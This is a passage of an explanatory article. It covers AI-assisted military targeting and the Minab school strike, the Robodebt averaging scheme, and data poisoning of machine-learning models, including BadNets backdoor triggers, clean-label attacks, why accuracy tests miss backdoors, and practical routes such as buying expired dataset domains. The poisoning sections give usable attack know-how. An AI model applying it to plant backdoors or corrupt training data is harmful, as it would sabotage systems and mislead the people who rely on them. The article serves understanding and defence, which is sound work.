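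Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven processed the IRGC label correctly, the software may have worked as designed, but the way people used it could still have contributed. According to Bloomberg, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which also left less time for somebody to notice a school.

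According to CSIS, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help, ten times what was possible before. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, they would have 480 working hours a day, enough to spend 4.8 hours on each of 100 targets but only 29 minutes on each of 1,000. In practice, much of the checking happens before a war, and reviewers look again in the last day or two before a strike. Even so, hundreds of locations joined the target set in the final weeks, and people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked.

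Volume and haste multiply each other. If a military strikes *N* targets a day, a share *s* of the records wrongly describe a civilian site as military, and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, then

wrongful strikes per day = *N* × *s* × (1 − *c*)

If *s* is 1% and *c* is 90%, both invented figures, 100 targets a day would lead to one wrongful strike every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, there would be one wrongful strike a day, or five if haste lowers the share of errors caught to 50%. The formula leaves out the accuracy of the model that ranks the targets because even a very good model passes on the error if it relies on the label.

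CSIS is more favourable, arguing that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people still validate the AI's labels and no longer spend most of their time gathering data. Drew Cukor, a former head of the project, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time that way. In an army exercise, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. This is good evidence of efficiency, but it does not show how often the targets were wrong. The time saved improves accuracy only if commanders use some of it for verification instead of using it all to strike more targets.

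There is little evidence from earlier wars. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Outsiders cannot isolate Maven's effect because the number of strikes that used it is classified.

### Who decided, and what the Pentagon has published

CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in Minab. His view is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting, which did not claim that the software ordered or carried out the attack. US procedure requires a human, usually a three-star commander, to approve each target. The name of the person who approved this one is not public.

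Having a person make the decision offers little protection if they have no time to look beyond the record. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. MyJoyOnline quoted Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London warning that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to rely on it.

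An optional step called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but the reporting does not establish whether it used target vetting.

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the strike. Cohen reported that within a week, two stages of damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike, while a US official said that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. An investigating officer had sent findings to CENTCOM in April, and lawmakers demanded their release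 in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, that the Pentagon had still not released it.

President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible. In July he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike. The Pentagon was quicker in 2021, when it accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an August drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul.

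### Robodebt

Wrong decisions can also come from accurate records. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income employers had reported to the tax office. A person's benefit payment depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures typically covered a whole year.

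Suppose someone earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, with no earnings. The person correctly reports no income while on benefits, and the tax office correctly records 13,000 dollars for the year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight. The calculation below uses a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 dollars.

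| | Actual | After averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in each payment | $0 | ($500 − $100) × 0.5 = $200 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

The person owes nothing, but the scheme calculates a debt of 2,600 dollars. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns 500 dollars every fortnight, so a trial on people with steady jobs would not have revealed the fault. But people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim benefits for part of a year.

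Before Robodebt, officials usually sought payslips or contacted employers when the two sets of figures disagreed. The scheme shifted that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips several years old. If they could not find them or did not reply, the scheme often used the average. The number of notices rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at its peak. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was not valid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging did not fit the law.

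Robodebt used simple division rather than a trained model, but it is relevant to AI systems because a trained model would lack the same information. An annual total of 13,000 dollars is consistent with thousands of patterns of work, and training cannot reveal which one a particular person followed. A model could learn which patterns are common and make a better guess, or it could flag the total as insufficient and request payslips. But if its designers require a debt figure for every case, it will produce one, probably with a more convincing explanation than Robodebt gave.

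### Data, model, procedure or people

After a failure like these, each party has a reason to blame another. A supplier can blame the customer's data, and an official can blame the software. One way to test such claims is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if only one element had been different. The first question is whether correct data alone would have prevented it.

| Change made on its own | Minab | Robodebt |
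| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the wrong records | Probably prevents the strike, because planners remove known schools from the target list | Prevents nothing, because the records were already correct |
| Use a better model on the same records | Prevents nothing if the model relies on the label | Prevents nothing if the model must still turn an annual total into a debt |
| Check outside the record before acting | Probably prevents the strike, because recent images and public listings pointed to a school | Prevents the false debt, because payslips show the earnings in each fortnight |

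By this test, Minab was a data failure but Robodebt was not. However, the last change or obeying the alerts would probably also have prevented the harm in Minab. The test identifies a cause without which the harm would not have happened, and one event can have several such causes. An inquiry that stopped at "outdated intelligence" would miss the commanders who overrode the alerts and the cuts to the staff who updated the no-strike list.

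Whether correct data would have prevented the strike on the Minab school also depends on facts that the Pentagon has not disclosed. One of the Post's sources said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the school by mistake. If the military was aiming at the depot, correcting the school's entry might have changed nothing. For Robodebt, the answer depends on what counts as correct data. Every figure was true, but fortnightly figures from employers would have prevented the false debts, so the data could be called incomplete. However, the department knew that its figures were annual and chose to divide them anyway, so the failure seems better described as one of procedure.

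Some failures involve no faulty record. Shabibi describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating it as a threat.

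Albergotti argues in Semafor that people were to blame in Minab, partly because AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images, he points out, could have revealed the school. That is a good case for an automated cross-check, and some targeting experts have proposed one that would compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The benefit would come from the independent source, though, and the check would need protection against false information planted in that source. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that if AI simply copies current military tasks, it can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

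The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so an outdated database does not by itself excuse the people who relied on it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. No agency can keep thousands of entries permanently correct, so commanders have to plan for some of them being wrong. They could, for example, require a recent image before approving any target whose entry is more than a year old, and let nobody waive the rule to save time.

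## What data poisoning is and how it works

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately inserts or alters training examples to change what a model learns, whereas nobody set out to corrupt the data behind the Minab strike or the Robodebt notices. The training program still runs as its developers intended, but by fitting the model to the poisoned examples, it produces the behaviour the attacker wants.

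### What counts as poisoning

If a driving system reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, data poisoning is only one of at least four possible causes.

| Cause | Usual name | What would remove the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tired worker mislabelled some training photographs | Noise | Correct the labels and retrain |
| An attacker added training photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled "speed limit" | Data poisoning | Delete those photographs and retrain |
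| An attacker edited the weights of the finished model | Model poisoning | Restore the original weights |
| An attacker put a specially designed sticker on a real sign | Evasion | Take the sticker off |

Noise and poisoning can produce identical records. If a worker labels a stop sign "speed limit", nobody can tell from the file whether the worker was tired or bribed. Noise and poisoning differ in which records are wrong, as in the earlier example of the insider who changed 100 fraud labels.

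NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion, which leaves the model unchanged and alters the input it receives after training. By 2017, researchers had designed stickers that made networks trained without tampering misread stop signs, but the stickers had to exploit mistakes the networks already made. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) point out that an attacker who controls the training can choose any sticker, including an inconspicuous one.

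Poisoning can also work when the attacker has no access to the input. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) give the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but it can send messages of its own that end up in the filter's training data.

Data poisoning affects a model's weights only through the data used in training, whereas in model poisoning the attacker changes the weights directly. A participant in training a shared model can do this by sending back false updates, and a supplier can do it by delivering a doctored model.

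*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses "poisoning" in a newer sense, applying "knowledge poisoning" to malicious content planted in the collection of documents that a language model searches while in use. Such an attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the planted document removes the problem, whereas deleting a poisoned training example doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

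Retraining a model on data gathered in operation gives attackers an opening to poison it, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). NIST describes software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain this software because a plant's normal readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector then accepts a real attack as normal. Frequent retraining helps the detector keep up with drift but gives an attacker more chances to poison it.

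### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

Researchers usually sort poisoning attacks by their goal. The examples below are illustrations.

| Goal | Example in a benefit-fraud model | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General degradation | The model flags so many honest claims that the department stops using it | Falls clearly |
| One targeted error | The model passes one particular person's fraudulent claim | Hardly changes |
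| Backdoor | The model passes any claim that names a certain invented employer, which is the trigger | Hardly changes |

Security specialists classify general degradation as an attack on availability, because it makes the system useless, and the other two as attacks on the integrity of the model's answers. Poisoning does not always violate the integrity of the data, since somebody who posts a poisoned photograph on their own website has not altered any data without authorization.

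Some attacks don't fit the table neatly. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as everyone who shares certain characteristics, and "sponge" poisoning, which slows the model without changing its answers. Backdoors demand the most from the attacker because, according to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input the model later receives.

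Attacks also differ in which part of the training data the attacker controls. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels, as a corrupt fraud investigator could do when reviewing claims. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the content, so every label looks correct. A claimant could carry out this kind of attack, because claimants write their own claims but don't decide which ones are labeled as fraud. Other attackers control both the content and the labels. Many attackers can only add examples because they have no access to the existing data.

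An attacker can poison a model by controlling the content of its training data, without changing the labels. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this against a spam filter, using spam emails that contained long runs of words from legitimate messages. After training on these emails, all correctly labelled as spam, the filter associated ordinary words with spam and began blocking legitimate mail.

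Poisoning attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers know this much, but developers study this case because it shows the worst outcome. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send the model queries, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. Attackers without full knowledge usually train a surrogate, a similar model built on similar data, and design the poison against it. The poison often works on the real model too, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries. Cinà and colleagues call this a black-box attack, while NIST calls it grey-box because the attacker has to know something about the data, so "black-box" success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

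Some real attackers apparently needed no knowledge of the model. Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it in 2016, as a practical case of data poisoning.

### How far one record can move a model

A very simple classifier shows why a single record can matter. It sorts cases into two classes by one number. Training averages the examples in each class and sets a threshold midway between the two averages. With 100 examples in each class and averages of 0 and 10, the threshold is 5.

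An attacker now changes the value of one second-class example from 10 to 1,000, which corrupts 0.5% of the 200 training examples. The class average becomes (99 × 10 + 1,000) / 100 = 19.9, and the threshold moves to 9.95. If the genuine second-class cases are spread evenly around 10, nearly half of them now fall below the threshold, and the classifier puts them in the wrong class.

An attacker who can only add examples does almost as well. Adding one value of 1,000 to the original 100 values raises the average to 19.8 and the threshold to 9.9.

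If the developers reject any value above 20, the most damaging value an attacker can use is 20, which moves the average to 10.1 and the threshold only to 5.05. To push the threshold to 9.95 with values of 20, the attacker would have to replace 99 of the 100 examples.

Because the check limits the size of each change, the attacker has to change a larger share of the records. The check also discards any genuine value above 20, and filtering real data is much harder than checking one number.

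### The two-level problem

Researchers describe the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. With slightly simplified symbols, the version that Cinà and colleagues give is:

Attacker: choose *P* from *A* to make *H*(*V*, *w*) as large as possible,

Learner: where *w* is the set of weights that makes *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, *w*) as small as possible.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the threshold example |
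| --- | --- | --- |
| *D* | The clean training data | The 199 untouched examples |
| *P* | The poisoned examples | The one replaced value, *x* |
| *D* ∪ *P* | The two combined, which the learner trains on | All 200 examples |
| *A* | The poisoned examples that the attacker is able to use | Any number, or any number up to 20 |
| *w* | The model's weights | The two averages, which fix the threshold |
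| *L* | The learner's loss, a measure of error on the training data | The squared distances of the examples from their class average |
| *V* | Clean examples on which the attacker measures the harm | New cases from both classes |
| *H* | The harm | The share of those cases that the model gets wrong |

The learner's problem sits inside the attacker's. The attacker cannot set *w* but can only choose *P*, and training then determines *w*.

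The same framework covers the other goals if *H* changes. For a targeted error, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen wrong answer on particular cases and stay accurate on everything else. For a backdoor, those particular cases are all the ones that contain the trigger.

In the threshold example, the inner problem has an exact solution because the average minimises the squared distances. The threshold is 4.95 + *x*/200, and the attacker can see from this formula that the largest permitted *x* raises it most. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker has to train a model to find out what a given *P* does. If training takes an hour, comparing 10,000 candidates for *P* one after another takes nearly 14 months.

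An attacker who adjusts a poisoned point step by step to increase the model's error may not find the most damaging position. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed that the error has many separate peaks as the point moves, so the search may stop at a low one. Poisoned points also interact, so the most damaging pair may not consist of the two points that do the most damage individually.

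Choosing which labels to flip is harder still. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten labels out of 100. Cinà and colleagues report that finding the best choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. With deep neural networks, even the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly. Training finds good weights rather than the best ones, and the result depends on the random starting values, so the attacker cannot predict *w* exactly. *MetaPoison* (2020) calls the full problem intractable for such networks and approximates it.

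The difficulty of computing the worst poisoning attack gives less protection than one might expect, because an attacker only needs a harmful set of points, not the most harmful one. It also makes defences hard to test, since a model that has survived every known attack may still fail against a better one. Certified defences try to address this by proving a limit on the damage an attack can do.

### Support vector machines

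NIST dates the earliest known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues sent fake network traffic to mislead a program that learned to recognise computer worms. This attack and the spam attack of 2008 each exploited the workings of one kind of program and did not draw on a general theory of poisoning.

Biggio and colleagues attacked the support vector machine, a standard method at the time. It separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary goes. Most of the training data could be removed without moving it, but one well-placed example can shift it a long way.

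The researchers trained the machine to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, using 100 training images. They took one image, gave it the wrong label, and changed its pixels in small steps, each time in the direction that raised the error fastest. In the runs they present, this single image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poisoned 7 ended up with a straighter lower part, more like a 1.

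Each run started with an ordinary label flip, and the error at that point was much lower than at the end. Most of the damage therefore came from choosing the image's content rather than from the wrong label alone.

The experiment was small, and its results varied considerably between runs. One image in about 100 is also a large share by today's standards. The attack assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which the researchers call generally unrealistic, although a surrogate dataset could stand in for it. It also assumed that the attacker controlled the label, which they describe as an important practical limitation. For example, a spammer can send any message, but the filter's users decide whether to mark it as spam.

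According to Cinà and colleagues, it was still unclear in 2022 whether a similar attack could ruin a deep neural network. The methods that had succeeded required altering a large part of the training set, which few attackers could do. Large networks resist this damage partly because they can memorise a few strange examples without changing their answers elsewhere. But Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that this ability also makes them easier to backdoor, because a network can memorise the attacker's rule while otherwise behaving normally.

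### BadNets

Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017. They imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network, tests the result on private data and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest company wants to pass that test and still control the network later.

Their first experiment used handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The researchers copied some of the training images, added the bright pixel and a false label to each copy, and put the copies in the training data. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes below it. On images with the trigger, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.9% of the time. In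 a harder version, where the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up, the attack still worked on more than 99% of images. Attacks succeeded with poisoned images making up as little as a tenth of the training data, which is still a large share.

The second experiment used US traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The researchers trained three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker, to classify stop signs bearing that sticker as speed-limit signs.

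| | No backdoor | Yellow square | Picture of a bomb | Picture of a flower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy does not show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by between 4 and 12 points. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed the drop. But a customer who outsources the training usually has no honestly trained network for comparison, and might take 76% accuracy to mean that a type of sign is hard to classify. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

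The researchers then tested whether a backdoor survives retraining. Developers often take a published network, keep its early layers and retrain only the last ones for a new task. The researchers did this with another backdoored network, using clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, so the backdoor still reduced accuracy, though it no longer reliably produced the same answer.

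Their headline figure is larger, an average drop of 25 points, but they got it by also multiplying some of the network's weights by 20 before passing the network on. That step is model poisoning by the definitions above. The two attacks look alike to a customer who receives a finished model, but an attacker who could only contribute training images could not carry out the second.

### Attacks in which every label looks correct

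The poisoned images in BadNets had false labels, which a person could notice. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested how easily such images could be found. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 others, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 whose labels fitted worst, so a person who checked those 300 would probably have discovered the attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also finds that mislabelled poisons are often the easiest kind to detect.

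Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can poison an image network using correctly labeled pictures. The network's early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer uses these to choose a class. Two pictures can look different to a person but have almost the same features. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that it still looked like the same dog, but its features nearly matched those of a particular fish. A person would correctly label the altered photograph "dog", but when the last layer learns to associate its features with that label, it will probably also classify the fish as a dog.

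One test of data poisoning used a network that distinguished dogs from fish. Only its last layer was retrained, on 1,800 ordinary photographs and one altered one. The attack made the network misclassify the target picture in all 1,099 trials, each of which had a different target. The network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Its accuracy on the other pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

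The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example exactly, including the altered one. The researchers note that this success rate is not generally achievable. They also assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights, which is plausible when a developer starts from a published network.

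The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained all the layers. The early layers then learned to tell the altered picture from the target, and a single altered picture no longer worked. With 50 altered pictures, each containing a faint image of the target, the attack made the network call a bird a dog in about 60% of trials. In another test, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% for those the network had found hardest to recognise. An unusual case is easier to attack because it has few similar examples around it to keep the network's answer correct.

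Later attacks relaxed some of these assumptions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu and colleagues, 2019) presented poisons that worked on networks unknown to the attacker, and *MetaPoison* was the first to succeed against networks trained from random starting weights. But Cinà and colleagues report that these attacks generally become less effective as the attacker knows less, and that in a comparison of many poisoning methods, success depended heavily on the experimental conditions. A success rate from one laboratory set-up is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a deployed system.

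All these attacks targeted particular images. The obvious way to plant a backdoor with correct labels is to put the trigger on images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, such as birds labelled "bird". This failed when Turner and colleagues tried it. Even when they poisoned 25% of the images, the trigger worked more than half the time for only one class.

The earlier training rule, *η* × (*y* − *p*) × *x*, explains why. In these images the trigger is present and the label is the attacker's chosen class, so *x* and *y* are both 1. With a step size of 0.1, the trigger's weight changes by 0.1 × (1 − *p*), which depends on how probable the model already considers the label:

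| Poisoned image | Probability *p* of the label | Change in the trigger's weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clear bird, labelled "bird" | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| A bird that is hard to recognise, labelled "bird" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A car, labelled "bird" | 0.01 | 0.099 |

A model learns almost nothing about the trigger from a clear picture of a bird, because the rest of the picture already explains the label. It learns a great deal from a picture of a car labelled "bird", but a person can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues therefore altered pictures of birds so that a model found them hard to recognise while a person still saw a bird. The model then relied more on the trigger during training, and the backdoor worked.

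According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than backdoors that use wrong labels. But *Narcissus* (2022) reports a successful clean-label backdoor that poisoned only 0.05% of the training set, or one image in 2,000, by an attacker who had seen only representative examples of the chosen class.

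Most of this evidence comes from images, where an attacker can make changes too small for a person to see. Text can't be changed as finely, but *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists triggers made from single words, whole sentences and writing styles. Other researchers have measured how many poisoned documents it takes to poison a language model.

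### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a share *q* of the test cases contains the trigger, and the model is right on a share *a* of the ordinary cases and *t* of the triggered ones. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *t*

If no test case contains the trigger, the measured accuracy depends only on how the model handles cases without it, so a model that fails on every triggered case can score the same as one that fails on none. Attackers choose triggers that rarely occur by chance. If one case in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 random cases has only about a 1% chance of including even one. Even then, the test would probably show just one extra error, which nobody would find suspicious.

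The backdoor also has to leave *a* unchanged, as it can in the simple fraud classifier. Suppose a fraud ring names the same invented employer in all its claims, and a corrupt investigator has marked the earlier ones as honest. Training might give this employer a weight of −8. A claim whose other facts add up to +2 has a fraud probability of 88%. If it names the employer, the sum drops to −6 and the probability to 0.2%. For every other claim, the employer's *x* is 0, so the weight contributes −8 × 0 = 0 and the answer stays the same.

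Large networks have no single weight for a trigger, but groups of units inside them can serve a similar function. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units that became active only when the sticker was present. The rest of the network responded as though the sticker were not there.

Researchers therefore report a second number, the attack success rate. Turner and colleagues define it as the share of test cases from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once the trigger is added. They exclude cases already in that class because the model would probably assign them to it anyway. With ten equally common classes, including them would give even a useless trigger a score of about 10%. Whoever planted the backdoor can easily compute the rate, but a customer who does not know the trigger cannot.

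Testing every possible trigger soon becomes impractical. The digit images in BadNets have 784 pixels, so a tester could check every one-pixel trigger of a given brightness, but there are about 15.6 billion possible four-pixel triggers of that brightness. Researchers have also used sunglasses, earrings and smiles as triggers for face recognition, and no list of pixel patterns would include those.

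Testing in live use helps only a little. Suppose 50 of a million claims contain the trigger, and investigators thoroughly check 10,000 claims chosen at random. The sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50. If it does, the investigators might recognise that claim as a fraud the model missed, but any imperfect model misses some frauds, so one miss does not point to a backdoor.

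Accuracy tests are much better at detecting poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance. NIST notes that these attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics. The simple threshold classifier, for example, would score noticeably lower after misclassifying nearly half of one class. These tests work only if the attacker has not also poisoned the test cases.

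## How outsiders reach training data

In most of the laboratory attacks above, the poison was already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) observes that a vast literature assumes this, and examines how an attacker would get the poison there. The method depends on where developers get their data, because sources differ in who can alter them and what those people can control.

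| Route | Access needed | Who could have it | What the attacker controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public web pages | A website that crawlers visit | Anyone | The page, but not whether a developer uses it |
| Datasets that list web addresses | Ownership of a listed address | Anyone who buys an expired domain | The picture, but not its caption |
| Editable reference sites | An edit at the right moment | Anyone, until moderators block them | The text, for minutes or hours |
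| Shared datasets and models | An account on a public repository | Anyone whose upload others trust | The whole file |
| Hired labellers and contractors | A job | People who pass the recruiter's checks | The content or labels of their own items |
| User feedback | A user account | Anyone, often several times over | Ratings and conversations |
| Break-ins to storage | Stolen credentials or a software flaw | Criminals, spies, insiders | Whatever the credentials let them change |

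### Public web pages

Developers of language models collect much of their text with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they find. Many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of pages. Anyone can publish a page that a crawler might copy, but the developer may filter it out later.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 English articles from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian propaganda sites, in the Common Crawl web archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if the archive held only one billion pages, those articles would make up 0.004% of it. DFRLab expects them to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. However, a count of archived pages does not show how many of them developers trained on or whether any model's answers changed.

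### Campaigns to spoil training data

Some people poison web data openly, as a protest. In January 2024, Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists. It can change a picture of a dog so slightly that a person still sees a dog, while a model computes features closer to those of a cat. If a developer copies enough of these pictures with the caption "dog" and trains an image generator on them, the generator starts drawing cats when people ask for dogs. In the team's own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a concept such as "dog" in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL.

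Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that developers would rather pay artists for a licence. The people behind Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, want to damage AI itself. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages. A crawler that follows one receives a practically endless stream of code containing logic errors and other bugs. An unnamed insider told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

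On its website, the project agrees with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and says it intends "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider argued that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread worldwide, so only weapons are left. According to Red Hot Cyber, the participants also distrust regulation because the largest AI companies lobby against it, and supporters hope mass poisoning could hasten the industry's collapse.

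TechRadar objects that AI already makes factual mistakes, and that adding more bad information would worsen the problems critics complain about. This objection is stronger against Poison Fountain than against Nightshade. An artist who uses Nightshade alters only their own pictures, so a developer can avoid the harm by not using them. Poison Fountain's code can reach any crawler that follows the links, including one run by a university or a small company with few resources for filtering. The campaign also cannot damage the developers' product without harming its users. If the code did get through, the first to suffer would probably be programmers who asked a model for help and received faulty code.

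No published measurement appears to show that the poisoned code announced by Poison Fountain's organisers has made a deployed model worse. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the idea to research on how practical poisoning is, but that research measured models in laboratories. Landymore wrote at the launch that it remained to be seen how many websites would join and whether AI companies could easily remove the material. There also appears to be no published measurement of Nightshade making a deployed model worse, as its results come from models that its makers trained or adapted themselves.

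### Buying expired web addresses

A protester who posts a page cannot know which dataset will include it. Carlini and colleagues looked for attacks without this uncertainty, and found one that exploits how researchers share very large image datasets. LAION-5B, for example, has five billion captioned pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of such a dataset usually publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Each user then downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers collected them.

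Some image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and the pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. A website's owner rents its domain name, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can take it over. The new owner can then put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset from then on will receive it. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because the dataset's maintainer and its users see different content at the same address.

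Although an attacker can't change the captions, they can choose which pictures to replace based on their captions. For example, to make a model label a particular photograph "goldfish", an attacker could buy domains whose pictures have captions mentioning goldfish and serve that photograph instead.

The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to find out how many pictures an attacker could replace. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a seller listed it, and ranked the domains by pictures per dollar. They later added three datasets from 2023. The table gives their figures for five datasets.

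| Dataset | Year | Pictures on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

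Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000. By buying the cheapest domains, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year at 2023 prices.

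The attack works only if people still download the pictures. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and recorded who requested the missing files, returning an error message so that nobody received a false picture. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's image addresses on the domains they had bought, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

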